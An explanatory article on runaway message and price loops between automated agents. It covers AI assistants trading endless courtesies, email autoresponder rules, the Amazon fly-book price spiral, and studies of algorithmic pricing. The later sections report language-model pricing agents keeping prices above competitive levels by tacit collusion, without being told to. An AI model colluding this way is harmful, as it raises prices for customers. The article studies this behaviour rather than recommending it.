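# Runaway feedback loops when personal AI assistants negotiate with other assistants

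## What is a runaway loop between personal assistants?

A runaway loop between personal assistants is an exchange in which each automatic message triggers the next and no effective limit stops it. It can arise when two people each let an AI program handle their correspondence and the programs start writing to each other. Even if both programs follow their instructions correctly, the result can be thousands of pointless messages or an absurd price.

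Programs of this kind are agents, a word with many competing definitions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of such programs in a live laboratory, uses it for a system powered by a language model that plans and takes actions toward a goal over several rounds. Taking actions distinguishes an agent from an ordinary chatbot, which can draft an email but doesn't send it. A personal assistant (or just assistant) is an agent that acts for one person, its user, in dealings with others. *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 of agents that would learn from their users and from agents assisting other people.

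As of late 2026, large companies sell assistants as consumer products. Meta's Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent*, 2026), and since November it can also call businesses to book appointments (Bell, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, 2026). OpenAI says its equivalent, a line of assistants named dots, schedules meetings and arranges travel (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Assistants do much of this work without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Some steps need the user's approval. For example, a dot may notice that a television has dropped in price since its user bought it, but it starts the refund request only after the user agrees.

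Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Having an account doesn't imply regular use, though, and a survey of 7,675 people put use of agentic AI at only 8% of US adults, according to Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. Neither figure measures how often these assistants deal with other assistants. Agents do meet in public on Moltbook, a discussion site open only to AI agents, which registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. There is no count in these sources of how often agents meet on private errands such as lunches and refunds. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, as Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). The stated purpose is to let users forward threads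 they want help with, but other assistants could presumably write to those addresses too.

### What wakes an assistant

A language model produces text only when other software sends it text, so something has to start an assistant. In practice, this is either an incoming message or a timer.

OpenClaw shows both. It is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and connects a language model of their choice to messaging channels, stored memory, a scheduler and tools for taking actions. When a message arrives, the software passes it to the model with the assistant's standing instructions. The model then replies or uses a tool, and the turn ends. In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, OpenClaw assistants answered routine email this way without asking anyone, but referred odd or suspicious messages to their human.

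The timer is called the "heartbeat". According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, the software prompts the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. A half-hourly timer means 48 prompts a day unless the user restricts the hours. Each prompt is the same instruction to read a checklist file, if one exists, and follow it strictly. One sample checklist starts with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. In another, the model is to check for urgent unread email every half hour and look through the calendar every two hours.

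The design has some protection against needless messages, which could feed a loop. The default prompt includes the warning "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats" and instructs the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. The software discards that reply. By default, the text of a heartbeat reply is also not sent to any outside channel. A heartbeat can still do harm, because the checklist can direct the model to act during the turn. Shapira and colleagues give the example of replying to an email.

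OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes scheduled jobs, which handle errands with a fixed time. A job can run once, say in 20 minutes, or at a regular interval, and can send its output to a chat channel. The software keeps jobs in a database, so restarting the machine does not clear them.

The assistants of early 2026 had only limited independence. Shapira and colleagues found that humans started most of their agents' actions, and that heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run. Even after a software update fixed part of the problem, the agents did not set up long chains of self-directed work unless a person told them to. But a loop requires very little initiative, because the assistants only need to answer each other's messages.

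### A lunch that never finishes

Suppose that Marta and Joel want to have lunch, and that each has told an assistant to answer every message from a known contact promptly and politely. (The example is invented, but real assistants have done something similar: two of them in a laboratory kept up an exchange for nine days.)

Marta's assistant proposes lunch on Thursday at 12:30. Joel has a dentist's appointment then, so his assistant offers Friday at one. Marta's assistant accepts and suggests a noodle bar near both offices. Joel's assistant confirms, the lunch goes into both calendars, and the exchange ends after four messages.

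The fifth message is a thank-you from Marta's assistant. A person in Joel's place would read it and not reply. Joel's assistant treats it as a new message from a known contact, which its instruction covers, so it sends a sixth message saying that Marta is very welcome and that Joel looks forward to Friday. That is also a message from a known contact, so Marta's assistant replies that Marta looks forward to it as well and invites Joel to get in touch if anything changes. In the eighth message, Joel's assistant promises that he will and thanks Marta for being so flexible. By now the assistants are only exchanging courtesies, and neither has an instruction for when to stop.

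The speed of the loop depends on what triggers each assistant. If each incoming message starts a turn and a turn takes 30 seconds, the pair produce 2,880 messages a day. If each assistant checks its inbox only every half hour, they produce at most 96 a day, because each can reply only once per check. The slower loop may be worse, since 96 short emails a day in a thread that nobody opens could go unnoticed for weeks.

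Then there is the bill. AI companies measure and charge for the use of a language model in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word. A model has no memory of a conversation except what the software sends it, so an assistant that continues a thread typically rereads the thread at every turn. Say each message is 50 tokens long. Before writing message number *n*, the model reads the *n* − 1 messages already there, and over a thread of *N* messages the two assistants between them read

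50 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = 25 × *N* × (*N* − 1) tokens.

At 100 messages, the assistants have read about 250,000 tokens and written 5,000. At 1,000 messages, they have read about 25 million and written 50,000. The number of tokens written grows in proportion to the length of the thread, while the number read grows with the square of the length, at least until the software starts to shorten the history. OpenClaw's timed heartbeats have the same problem because they include the conversation history by default, but a setting starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, which sharply reduces token use.

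### Where useful repetition ends

Repetition can be useful. The first four messages about the lunch also formed a loop of sorts, since each triggered the next, and this is the kind of exchange assistants are meant to handle. The task limited how long it could last. Each proposal used up one possible time, so if Marta and Joel share ten free lunch hours in the month and neither assistant offers the same hour twice, the search ends after at most ten proposals. The messages from the fifth on have no such limit, because the assistants can always find another way to say thank you.

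The length of an exchange is a poor test of whether it is a runaway loop. Two assistants might need 200 messages to settle the terms of an apartment lease, and every one could be worth sending. The thank-you exchange, however, is already a runaway loop at the sixth message if nothing would stop it.

A runaway loop lacks a stopping rule, which is a condition that ends an exchange regardless of what the participants would say next. An example is "No more than 20 messages in a thread without a human reading it." An instruction like "Stop when the conversation seems finished" doesn't qualify, because it leaves the decision to the same model that wrote the last reply. Such an instruction may still work well most of the time. If a model leaves a closing courtesy unanswered nine times out of ten, nearly every thread ends within a few messages. If it does so one time in a hundred, the courtesies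 run to about a hundred messages on average. A change of model or a reworded instruction could shift an assistant from the first case to the second without anybody noticing.

The word "effective" in the definition also matters. Joel may have a monthly spending cap on his account with the AI company, which would end the exchange whatever either assistant said. But the cap would do so only after the money was spent, and it would also stop the rest of his assistant's work.

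### Four forms

The lunch example is the simplest kind of runaway loop, an exchange that never ends. Each message gets exactly one reply, so traffic stays steady, and the damage comes from the cost and clutter that build up.

Another kind of loop escalates a quantity, such as a price. Suppose the two assistants compete for one resold concert ticket, each instructed to beat the highest bid by 10%. The bidding starts at $20 and reaches about $2,350 after 50 raises, though each raise is modest and follows the instructions. A limit of 60 messages, which would have cut the thank-yous short, doesn't help here because the harm comes from the size of the bid, which is already this high before the limit is reached.

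Messages can also multiply. If five assistants share an email thread about a group lunch and each replies to all whenever another sends a message, the first message brings four replies. Each of those brings four more, so the next rounds contain 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 messages. This also harms people outside the thread who share the mail server. Timers can cause bursts without a loop when many jobs start at the same moment. OpenClaw guards against this by spreading recurring jobs set for the top of the hour over up to five minutes.

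The last form is drift, in which the conversation moves away from the task. Marta's assistant might guess from the noodle bar that Joel is a vegetarian and mention it in passing. Joel's assistant stores the remark as a fact about Joel and asks the restaurant for a special menu, and the two assistants then spend a dozen messages on the menu. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how such errors take hold. She followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and work toward common goals. Each agent has to condense its own memory, and it tends to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. If one agent fills a gap with an invention, others can record it and base decisions on it. The Village is a field observation without controls, so it cannot show how often this happens, but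 two personal assistants would have everything required for it to happen.

Real cases mix these forms, because a thread that never ends has more time to drift, and a drifting thread can pick up new participants. Distinguishing the forms is still useful because a limit that catches one can miss another, as in the ticket example.

### Why it is not an ordinary bug

Programs have always been able to get stuck repeating themselves, and programmers know how to handle it. When a single program loops, the fault is somewhere in its code, where one person can find it. In the meantime, whoever runs the machine can shut the program down.

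A search of Marta's assistant for the fault would find nothing. Its instruction to answer contacts politely works perfectly well as long as the contacts are people, because people stop. Any test against a human correspondent would pass. Joel's assistant would pass the same test. The loop exists only when the two are joined, and they belong to different owners, in the sense that Shapira and colleagues give the word: the person who sets an agent up and has administrative control over it. Marta can read the messages from Joel's assistant, but she cannot see the instructions behind them or change them. (With a commercial service the company running it has much of that control. If Marta and Joel both used Muse, Meta would be in a position to see both halves. If one of them used OpenClaw, no single party would.)

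The safeguards inside each system miss the loop for a related reason. OpenClaw's, for example, apply only to a single run. A heartbeat turn times out after at most ten minutes under the default settings, and a scheduled job that runs the model in its own session normally gets an hour. If a job has to switch models partway through, OpenClaw allows two more attempts and then, according to its documentation, "aborts instead of looping". But the lunch exchange consists of hundreds of separate runs, each of which reads one short email, writes another and finishes successfully within seconds, so the log would show no failures.

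Human oversight has a similar gap. Approval steps cover purchases and refunds, but nobody would want to approve every thank-you message. The new activity view for dots, which Ortiz describes, lets users watch background work and stop or redirect it, but this helps only if they look. An assistant could in principle ask for help, but Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognize when to hand a matter over to a human. A polite exchange about lunch also never looks like an emergency.

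Unlike a bug in a single program, a loop between two assistants needs both of them to keep replying, so either owner can end it by having their own assistant stop. Programmers relied on this decades ago when they wrote automatic email responders. It is hard to know when an assistant should stop, because the ninth message in the thread might be another thank-you or might contain the news that the noodle bar is closed on Fridays.

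## How did email autoresponders start loops, and what stopped them?

An out-of-office program sends the same prewritten reply to every email that arrives, whether or not the email needs an answer. Suppose Marta is away with her program running. Joel emails her on his last afternoon at work, then turns on his own program. Her program replies that she is back on the 14th. His program treats this reply as new mail and answers that he is back on the 21st, which triggers her notice again. If each reply takes five seconds, the two programs together send 17,280 replies a day.

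A stranger can start the same loop on purpose. Email return addresses are easy to forge, so a single message to Marta with Joel's return address would be enough. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) lists deliberate loops among the attacks that automatic responders make possible.

### The reply ratio

Exchanges like this die out, hold steady or grow depending on their reply ratio, which is the average number of automatic messages that one automatic message causes. For the two vacation programs, the ratio is exactly one because each notice triggers one more, so the traffic neither grows nor stops.

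If the average number of further messages that each automatic message causes, *r*, is below one, the exchange ends by itself. The first message causes *r* more on average, those cause *r*², and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) messages. The total is two messages when *r* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. An assistant that leaves one courtesy in a hundred unanswered has an *r* of 0.99. If the number of replies varies at random around an average of exactly one, the chain eventually ends by chance, but the expected number of messages before then is infinite.

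When each message triggers more than one reply on average, each generation of messages is larger than the last. Mailing lists used to cause this because a list forwards every message it receives to all its subscribers. Suppose three subscribers are on vacation, and each has an autoresponder that replies to the list and answers every message except its own. When somebody posts a question, all three programs answer it. Each of these 3 replies reaches the other two programs, so the next generation has 6 replies, and the ones after that have 12 and 24. Generation *k* contains 3 × 2^(*k* − 1) replies, and the running total is 3 × (2^*k* − 1). The programs have sent 3,069 replies after ten generations and more than three million after twenty.

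The list multiplies the traffic again because it sends every reply to every subscriber. With 500 subscribers, the 45 replies in the first four generations produce 22,500 deliveries.

With *n* such programs on a list, the reply ratio is *n* − 1. A single program just sends one useless reply to each post. When a second subscriber goes on vacation, the two programs reply to each other endlessly, and with a third, the number of replies grows each round. The five assistants in the group lunch thread had a reply ratio of four by the same arithmetic.

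Long before language models, programmers called this "sorcerer's apprentice mode", a term Moore's document uses for a bug in which receiving one message causes a program to send several, each of which triggers the bug again when it arrives. The reply ratio is therefore above one.

The loop ends if each program keeps a list of the senders it has answered and replies to each of them at most once a week. The question still brings three replies, and each program still answers the other two once, which adds six more. By then each program has answered every sender involved, so the exchange stops at nine replies. If another subscriber posts a question later that week, it adds only three.

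The rule doesn't change the first two generations of replies, but it ends the loop because each program eventually runs out of new senders to answer. With *n* programs, the cap is *n*² replies, so a list with 30 vacationing subscribers could still produce 900 replies to one question. In Marta and Joel's case, each program sends one notice and stops.

### ARMM, March 1993

One well-known loop of this period involved only one program. Usenet was a worldwide network of public discussion groups, and one of its users, Richard Depew, wrote a "cancelbot" to remove posts after they had appeared. A cancelbot looks for posts that match a pattern and sends out messages canceling them. Depew's was called ARMM, for Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, and it targeted posts from sites that let people write anonymously.

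According to the *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the part of the ARMM program that recognized anonymous posts also matched the control messages the program sent. ARMM reacted to its own output and posted more than 200 messages to news.admin.policy, a group for discussing how to run Usenet. The Jargon File dates this to the night of March 30, 1993, and Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* dates it to March 31. According to Skirvin's *Cancel Messages* (1999), a simple spelling error caused the flood, which ran for several hours until the program was switched off.

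There were only two hundred messages, and the harm came partly from their size. Each one added text to the subject line, identifier and other headers of the message before it, until the headers alone filled several screens. The total amount of text therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of messages, as the token bill does when two assistants chat. The messages crashed at least one mail system and annoyed people who paid line charges to receive Usenet. Some readers called the flood "spam", and as far as Templeton could establish, it was the first Usenet posting to get that name. Depew soon apologized.

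ARMM failed to ignore its own messages, the one precaution that even the three vacation programs took. That precaution is easy to add when one person controls the whole program. To stop loops between programs with different owners, programmers needed rules that each of them could follow independently.

### The rules of 2004

Moore's document appeared in August 2004 as RFC 3834, one of the numbered papers in which engineers publish internet standards. It starts from the principle that a responder must not blindly answer every message. Most of its detailed rules are recommendations ("should"), and a few are absolute ("must").

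The best known of them is a label in the email's header, a block of lines at the start of every email that programs read and most people never see. Moore's standard defines a line called "Auto-Submitted" and recommends that a responder set it to "auto-replied" in everything it sends. Scheduled messages that answer nobody, such as a nightly report, get "auto-generated". A responder should not answer any message whose label has a value other than "no". If both programs follow these rules, Joel's detects the label on Marta's first notice and doesn't reply, so the reply ratio is zero.

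The label needs cooperation, though less than one might think. A loop between two programs stops as long as one of them sets the label and the other checks for it. If Marta's program does both and Joel's does neither, they loop anyway, because Joel's program ignores her labels and she has none of his to find. (The standard also allows "Auto:" at the start of the subject line, but only for human readers. Moore warns programmers not to rely on it.)

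The second defense is an empty return address. Besides the sender's name that people see, an email has a separate return address for delivery failures and other automatic mail. A responder may leave this address empty, and must never reply to a message where it is empty. An old program that doesn't recognize the label may still stop here, because it has nowhere to send its reply. The rules for mail servers are stricter. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the specification of the protocol that carries email, requires failure notices to have an empty return address and forbids servers from sending a failure notice about another failure notice.

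Under the memory rule from the worked example, a program that tells people their correspondent is away should not send the same response to the same sender again for several days. Moore recommends seven as the default. This is the only one of the three defenses that doesn't depend on the other program. However badly the other responder is written, Marta's program would send it only one notice a week.

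Several other rules deal with mailing lists. A personal responder should reply only to the return address, since the "Reply-To" line may contain the address of a whole list. Each response should normally have one recipient, and the program should send a vacation notice only if the original message lists the user's own address as a recipient. A program that followed this last rule would have ignored the question in the three-responder example, which was addressed to the list. Moore reports that the check works well in practice. Stuart (2004), in *RFC3834*, recommended within the month that fellow network operators cite the new standard to subscribers whose programs kept answering lists.

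Responders should also keep their messages brief and leave out most of the original text. Moore's main reason was to prevent abuse, but the rule also keeps messages from growing the way ARMM's did.

These safeguards fail if programmers overlook them. The post *Better support for Auto-Submitted* describes a forum running on Discourse, a program for online discussions, whose administrator found 244,276 emails in the inbox that the forum monitors. The log of sent mail was full of "email_reject_auto_generated" notices to a Microsoft postmaster address. The name suggests that the forum software recognized the incoming mail as automatic but still replied to reject it. The forum had also sent hundreds of rejection notices to itself. The administrator considered the "auto-replied" label the best sign that the software should not have replied.

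### Counting servers, and a rule from chat

Email can also loop without any program writing a new message. Two servers with faulty routing rules can pass a single message back and forth indefinitely. To stop this, a server can count the "Received" lines in the message's header, since each server that handles the message adds one. Klensin's specification describes this as an effective way to detect loops, though rarely the best one, and advises servers that use it to set a high limit, normally at least 100 lines.

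The limit has to be high because legitimate mail can pass through many servers. Vetterlein (2023), in *suspected mail loop - Not*, investigated a message from IBM that looked like a loop and found that it had actually passed through 29 servers. Axway's *KB Article #102272*, a support note for a mail gateway, describes software that sets a message aside when it reaches 100 lines.

The number of "Received" lines is an early example of a hop count, a number in a message that records how many automatic steps led to it. But it counts only the steps in delivering one message. An automatic reply is a new message, so its count starts at zero. Marta's and Joel's vacation programs could exchange a million notices even if none of them had more than a few "Received" lines.

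The designers of Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early system for group conversation, built protection against loops into the message type. IRC has two commands for sending text, one for ordinary messages and one called NOTICE. Under the protocol in Kalt's *Internet Relay Chat* (2000), a program must never reply automatically to a NOTICE. A program that sends all its automatic replies as notices therefore cannot keep a loop going with any program that follows the rule. NOTICE works like the email label, except that the sender has to choose one of the two commands for every IRC message, whereas an email programmer can forget the label and send an automatic reply that looks like any other message.

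### An assistant passes every check

Moore sorted responders by whom they act for. A "service responder" gives access to a service, such as a calendar that accepts appointment requests by email. A "group responder" acts for many addresses, such as a virus scanner on a company's server. A "personal responder" acts for one recipient, and the definition explicitly includes a program that analyzes and classifies incoming mail and bases its reply on the result. Moore wrote this in 2004, but it describes an AI assistant answering its user's email fairly well, so on a plain reading the rules for personal responders already apply to assistants.

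In practice they would catch very little. For example, Joel's assistant might write the sixth message of the lunch thread, the first reply to a thank-you, from his own address, in fresh words and without a label. Some products, such as Qualtir's *Mail Agent for Gmail*, request permission to send email on the user's behalf.

Marta's assistant finds no label, so it treats the message as written by a human. The return address is Joel's, so it isn't empty. Marta is the only named recipient, so the mailing-list rules don't apply. The message has passed through only a few servers, far fewer than 100. As Moore words it, the weekly rule doesn't apply either, because it covers repeated notices that someone is away, and this is a new sentence about Friday's lunch. A stricter program could refuse to send any second reply within the week, as Moore's own example of a vacation program does, but hardly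 anyone would want an assistant that answers each friend only once a week.

Current advice to developers also assumes that unlabeled mail comes from a person. Nylas' *Detect out-of-office and auto-replies*, a guide from a company that sells email tools to programmers, recommends checking a reply's headers before passing it to an agent. The check is useful because, according to the guide, automatic replies make up 8 to 15 percent of responses to sales emails during holiday periods. But it only separates vacation notices from other mail, on the grounds that human replies lack these headers, so it would treat an unlabeled reply from another assistant as human.

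### Do current assistants set the label?

The clearest evidence comes from Hermes Agent, an assistant made by Nous Research, which follows half of the rule. According to Nous Research's *Email Setup*, as it stood in November 2026, the software silently ignores incoming mail that has an "Auto-Submitted" header or comes from addresses such as "noreply@". It also filters out its own messages to prevent reply loops. The same page lists the headers that keep Hermes's replies in the right thread, but "Auto-Submitted" is not among them. A copy of the Hermes email code from July 2026 confirms that the functions that send mail fill in the sender, recipient, subject, date and threading information, but never set "Auto-Submitted".

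So Hermes checks incoming mail for a label that it doesn't put on its own. If two Hermes agents wrote to each other, each would find no label and treat the other's mail as written by a person. Each reply does carry an identifier that begins with "hermes-", which would identify the sender as Hermes, but the code that screens for automatic mail doesn't check it.

Hermes has a different safeguard that would often help. By default, it ignores any address its user hasn't listed. An optional setting lets it send a stranger one polite refusal, then nothing for 24 hours, which is similar to Moore's memory rule. But if Marta and Joel want their assistants to arrange lunches, each will list the other's assistant. Hermes checks its inbox every 15 seconds by default, so the pair could exchange up to 11,520 messages a day unless one of the models left a message unanswered. This scenario is inferred from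 the code and documentation, not from a reported incident.

We can't tell from one product what the others do, and the code behind Muse and dots is not public. A developer might also have a good reason to leave the label off. If Joel's assistant labeled its mail, Marta's Hermes would ignore its first message, and the lunch would never happen. The 2004 rule stops loops by stopping all automatic replies to automatic messages. That works for vacation notices, which need no answer, but two assistants need several replies to arrange a lunch.

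It also isn't always clear which messages should carry the label. Moore's standard forbids "auto-replied" on messages that a person wrote, but a user may dictate an email, approve a draft or just tell the assistant to handle something. Contributors to Django, a toolkit for building websites, faced a milder form of this problem in 2024 when they debated whether its outgoing mail should carry the label by default. One objection in *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default* was that a help-desk worker's reply to a customer goes out through the same software as automatic mail, even though a person wrote it. Another was that some email delivery services don't accept the header, so the change would break existing sites. *Agent Attribution Header Fields* (Chuang and Gustafsson, 2026) proposes separate headers that would mark a message as an agent's without signalling that the recipient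 should ignore it.

The memory of past replies is the easiest part of the old rules to reuse, because Marta can apply it whatever Joel's assistant does. A limit of one reply a week is too low, since the fourth message of the lunch thread would have to wait until the following week. A limit of 20 replies per sender would not interrupt that thread. If both assistants had this limit, the thread would end after at most 41 messages. With the same limit, the three programs on the mailing list would stop at 123 replies instead of nine. The program would have to count every reply regardless of wording, or newly worded thank-yous would get past the limit. Even then, the limit would be too low for the lease negotiation and too high for the concert ticket bidding.

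## How did two pricing programs drive a book to $23.7 million?

The concert ticket bidding was invented, but a real price has run away in much the same way. In April 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon raised the price of a book about fruit flies from $2.2 million to $23.7 million. Each program changed its price only ten times during that rise, so a limit of 20 changes would not have stopped either of them.

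Michael Eisen (2011), the biologist who found the listing, gives the best account in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his lab wanted a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Amazon had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen suspected a joke, but both sellers looked like real businesses, one with more than 8,000 ratings in the past year and the other with more than 125,000.

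He kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The pattern held every day for the next week.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. He assumed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it guarantees the higher price. His preferred explanation was that bordeebook had no copy. It would rely on its better ratings to attract a buyer, then buy profnath's copy to fill the order, and the 27% markup would cover the cost and leave a profit. Both rules are reasonable if the other seller's price doesn't change.

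### The gain

The gain of a loop is the factor by which a quantity is multiplied in one full round. Suppose bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *b*. Profnath moves to 0.9983 × *b*, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* = 1.268429 × *b*.

The gain is therefore about 1.2684, so the price rises by 27% a round and doubles roughly every three rounds. After *n* rounds it is *b* × 1.268429^*n*. Ten rounds multiply the price by 10.781, which takes $2,198,177.95 to about $23,698,697, or $41 more than the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. Rounding in the published factors is enough to explain the difference. The dates also leave room for ten daily rounds, since January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, reports that Eisen watched from April 8 to April 18.

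Nobody recorded how the climb began. At the same gain, a price of $134.97 would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak. The book would cost about $713 after the first week, which a shopper might attribute to scarcity, whereas the last round alone added $5 million.

On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. But the price soon rose again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported it at $237.19 on April 23, and the newsletter site AskWoody reported on April 26 that bordeebook had the only new copy, for $976.98. The old rules would have taken bordeebook from $134.97 to about $171, $217 and then $275, so they don't account for the $237.19. Somebody had probably changed a rule or typed in a price by hand.

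When two sellers each set their price by multiplying the other's by a fixed factor, prices grow without limit if the product of the two factors is above one, fall toward zero if it is below one, and stay the same if it is exactly one. Only the product matters, so prices climbed even though profnath's factor was below one. To stop the climb by changing its factor, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%. To stop it the same way, bordeebook would have had to keep its markup to 0.17% or less, which is useless for a reseller.

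Gain determines whether a price grows, just as the reply ratio determines whether the number of messages grows, but the two are independent. Each price change triggered one more, so the reply ratio was one and traffic stayed at two changes a day while the price grew.

The price would have leveled off if bordeebook had added a fixed $5 to profnath's price instead of 27%. Each round would then have multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 and added $5, so the price would have climbed ever more slowly toward $5 ÷ 0.0017, or about $2,941. That is still absurd for the book, but getting halfway there would have taken more than a year of daily rounds.

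### What one ceiling would have done

Eisen observed that neither program had a built-in sanity check on its prices. The simplest check is a price ceiling, which either seller could have added without the other's help.

A $200 ceiling on either program's price would have ended the climb within three rounds, starting from the prices of April 19. If profnath had the ceiling, bordeebook would have set its price at 1.270589 times $200, or $254.12. Profnath's rule would then have called for $253.69, but the ceiling would have kept it at $200, so bordeebook's price would have stayed at $254.12. If bordeebook had the ceiling instead, it would have stopped at $200 and profnath at $199.66.

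Like the vacation program's memory of past replies, a ceiling works because it does not depend on how the other program behaves. If one of the two assistants bidding on the concert ticket had been unable to go above $150, the bidding would have stopped after 21 or 22 raises, at $148 or $163 instead of $2,350.

But an absurd price doesn't prove there was a loop. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) describes a book on Amazon for $33,634.25 that another site offered for $17.76. By the next day the price had come down. One reader noticed that the two expensive copies were only 91 cents apart, which would fit a program that undercuts its rival. Another suspected that a seller had pasted a product number into the price column. Without a record like Eisen's of both sellers' prices over several rounds, we can't tell which explanation is right.

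### Pennies on Amazon

A gain below one should make prices fall instead of rise, and this seemed to happen on December 12, 2014, when goods on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as a penny. The affected sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) places the incident between 7 and 8 p.m. and mentions a video game retailer that had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. In EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, another merchant said he had lost £100,000 worth of stock within two hours.

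This was a software fault rather than a feedback loop. The company told EcommerceBytes that a problem with RepricerExpress had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon. A loop would probably not have lowered prices that fast, either. If two sellers keep undercutting each other by 1%, each round multiplies the price by 0.9801 (the gain), and a £50 item takes about 424 rounds to reach a penny. To do that in an hour, the programs would have had to complete a round every eight or nine seconds.

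Real downward loops may be short because a falling price attracts a customer, who ends the loop by buying the item. An upward loop can run for weeks because nobody buys a paperback for $2 million.

Price limits can contain both a software fault and a feedback loop. The week before the incident, Amazon UK had told its sellers that from January 2015 they would need to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product. If they didn't, Amazon would apply its own rules and deactivate a listing when it detected a likely pricing error. Many repricing tools also offer such limits, but a limit inside a faulty tool may fail along with the tool, whereas Amazon's check runs separately.

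### High prices that stay put

A price of $23 million is easy to recognize as a mistake, but pricing programs can also settle at a moderately high price, at customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers keep the price up without any agreement.

They measure it against the competitive price and the monopoly price. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in the current round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to earn the most in total.

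*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the classic experiment. The pricing programs used Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a score for every price in every situation, and updated one score after each round. In the basic version, two programs each chose from 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous round, so each had 225 situations and 3,375 scores to learn. They picked prices at random at first, then gradually less often.

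Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. They still earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competitive sellers. They kept the price up by punishing undercutting. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers took away the programs' memory, which made punishment impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared.

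The experiment's main weakness as a warning was that its programs were slow to settle. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 rounds, which is more than 2,300 years at the fly book's pace of one round a day.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore looked for sudden changes in each station's behavior. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in an article with the same title. The researchers measured how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station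 as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that choose to buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted. They estimated that the software raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

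This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps a station predict demand, because that should also benefit a station on its own. Adopters also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut immediately by cutting their own prices, much like the programs in the laboratory. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software, and they couldn't tell whether neighboring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies involved.

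### Language models need only a few hundred rounds

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the long training period by using language models, which are already trained. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and never mentioned cooperation. They tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each.

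Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the wording affected how high prices went, which few merchants would guess. Prices were higher with the version that only repeated the importance of profit than with the one that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price, compared with the original run, by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. So text expressing fear of a price war does push prices up, though each sentence had only a small effect.

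Newer models still do this. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Real competitors are unlikely to all use the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested eleven combinations of small models from four companies, with four sellers in each market and 20 runs of 200 rounds per combination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers used the same model. A profit share of 0% means competitive profits, and 100% means monopoly profits.

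| Model | Share of extra profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
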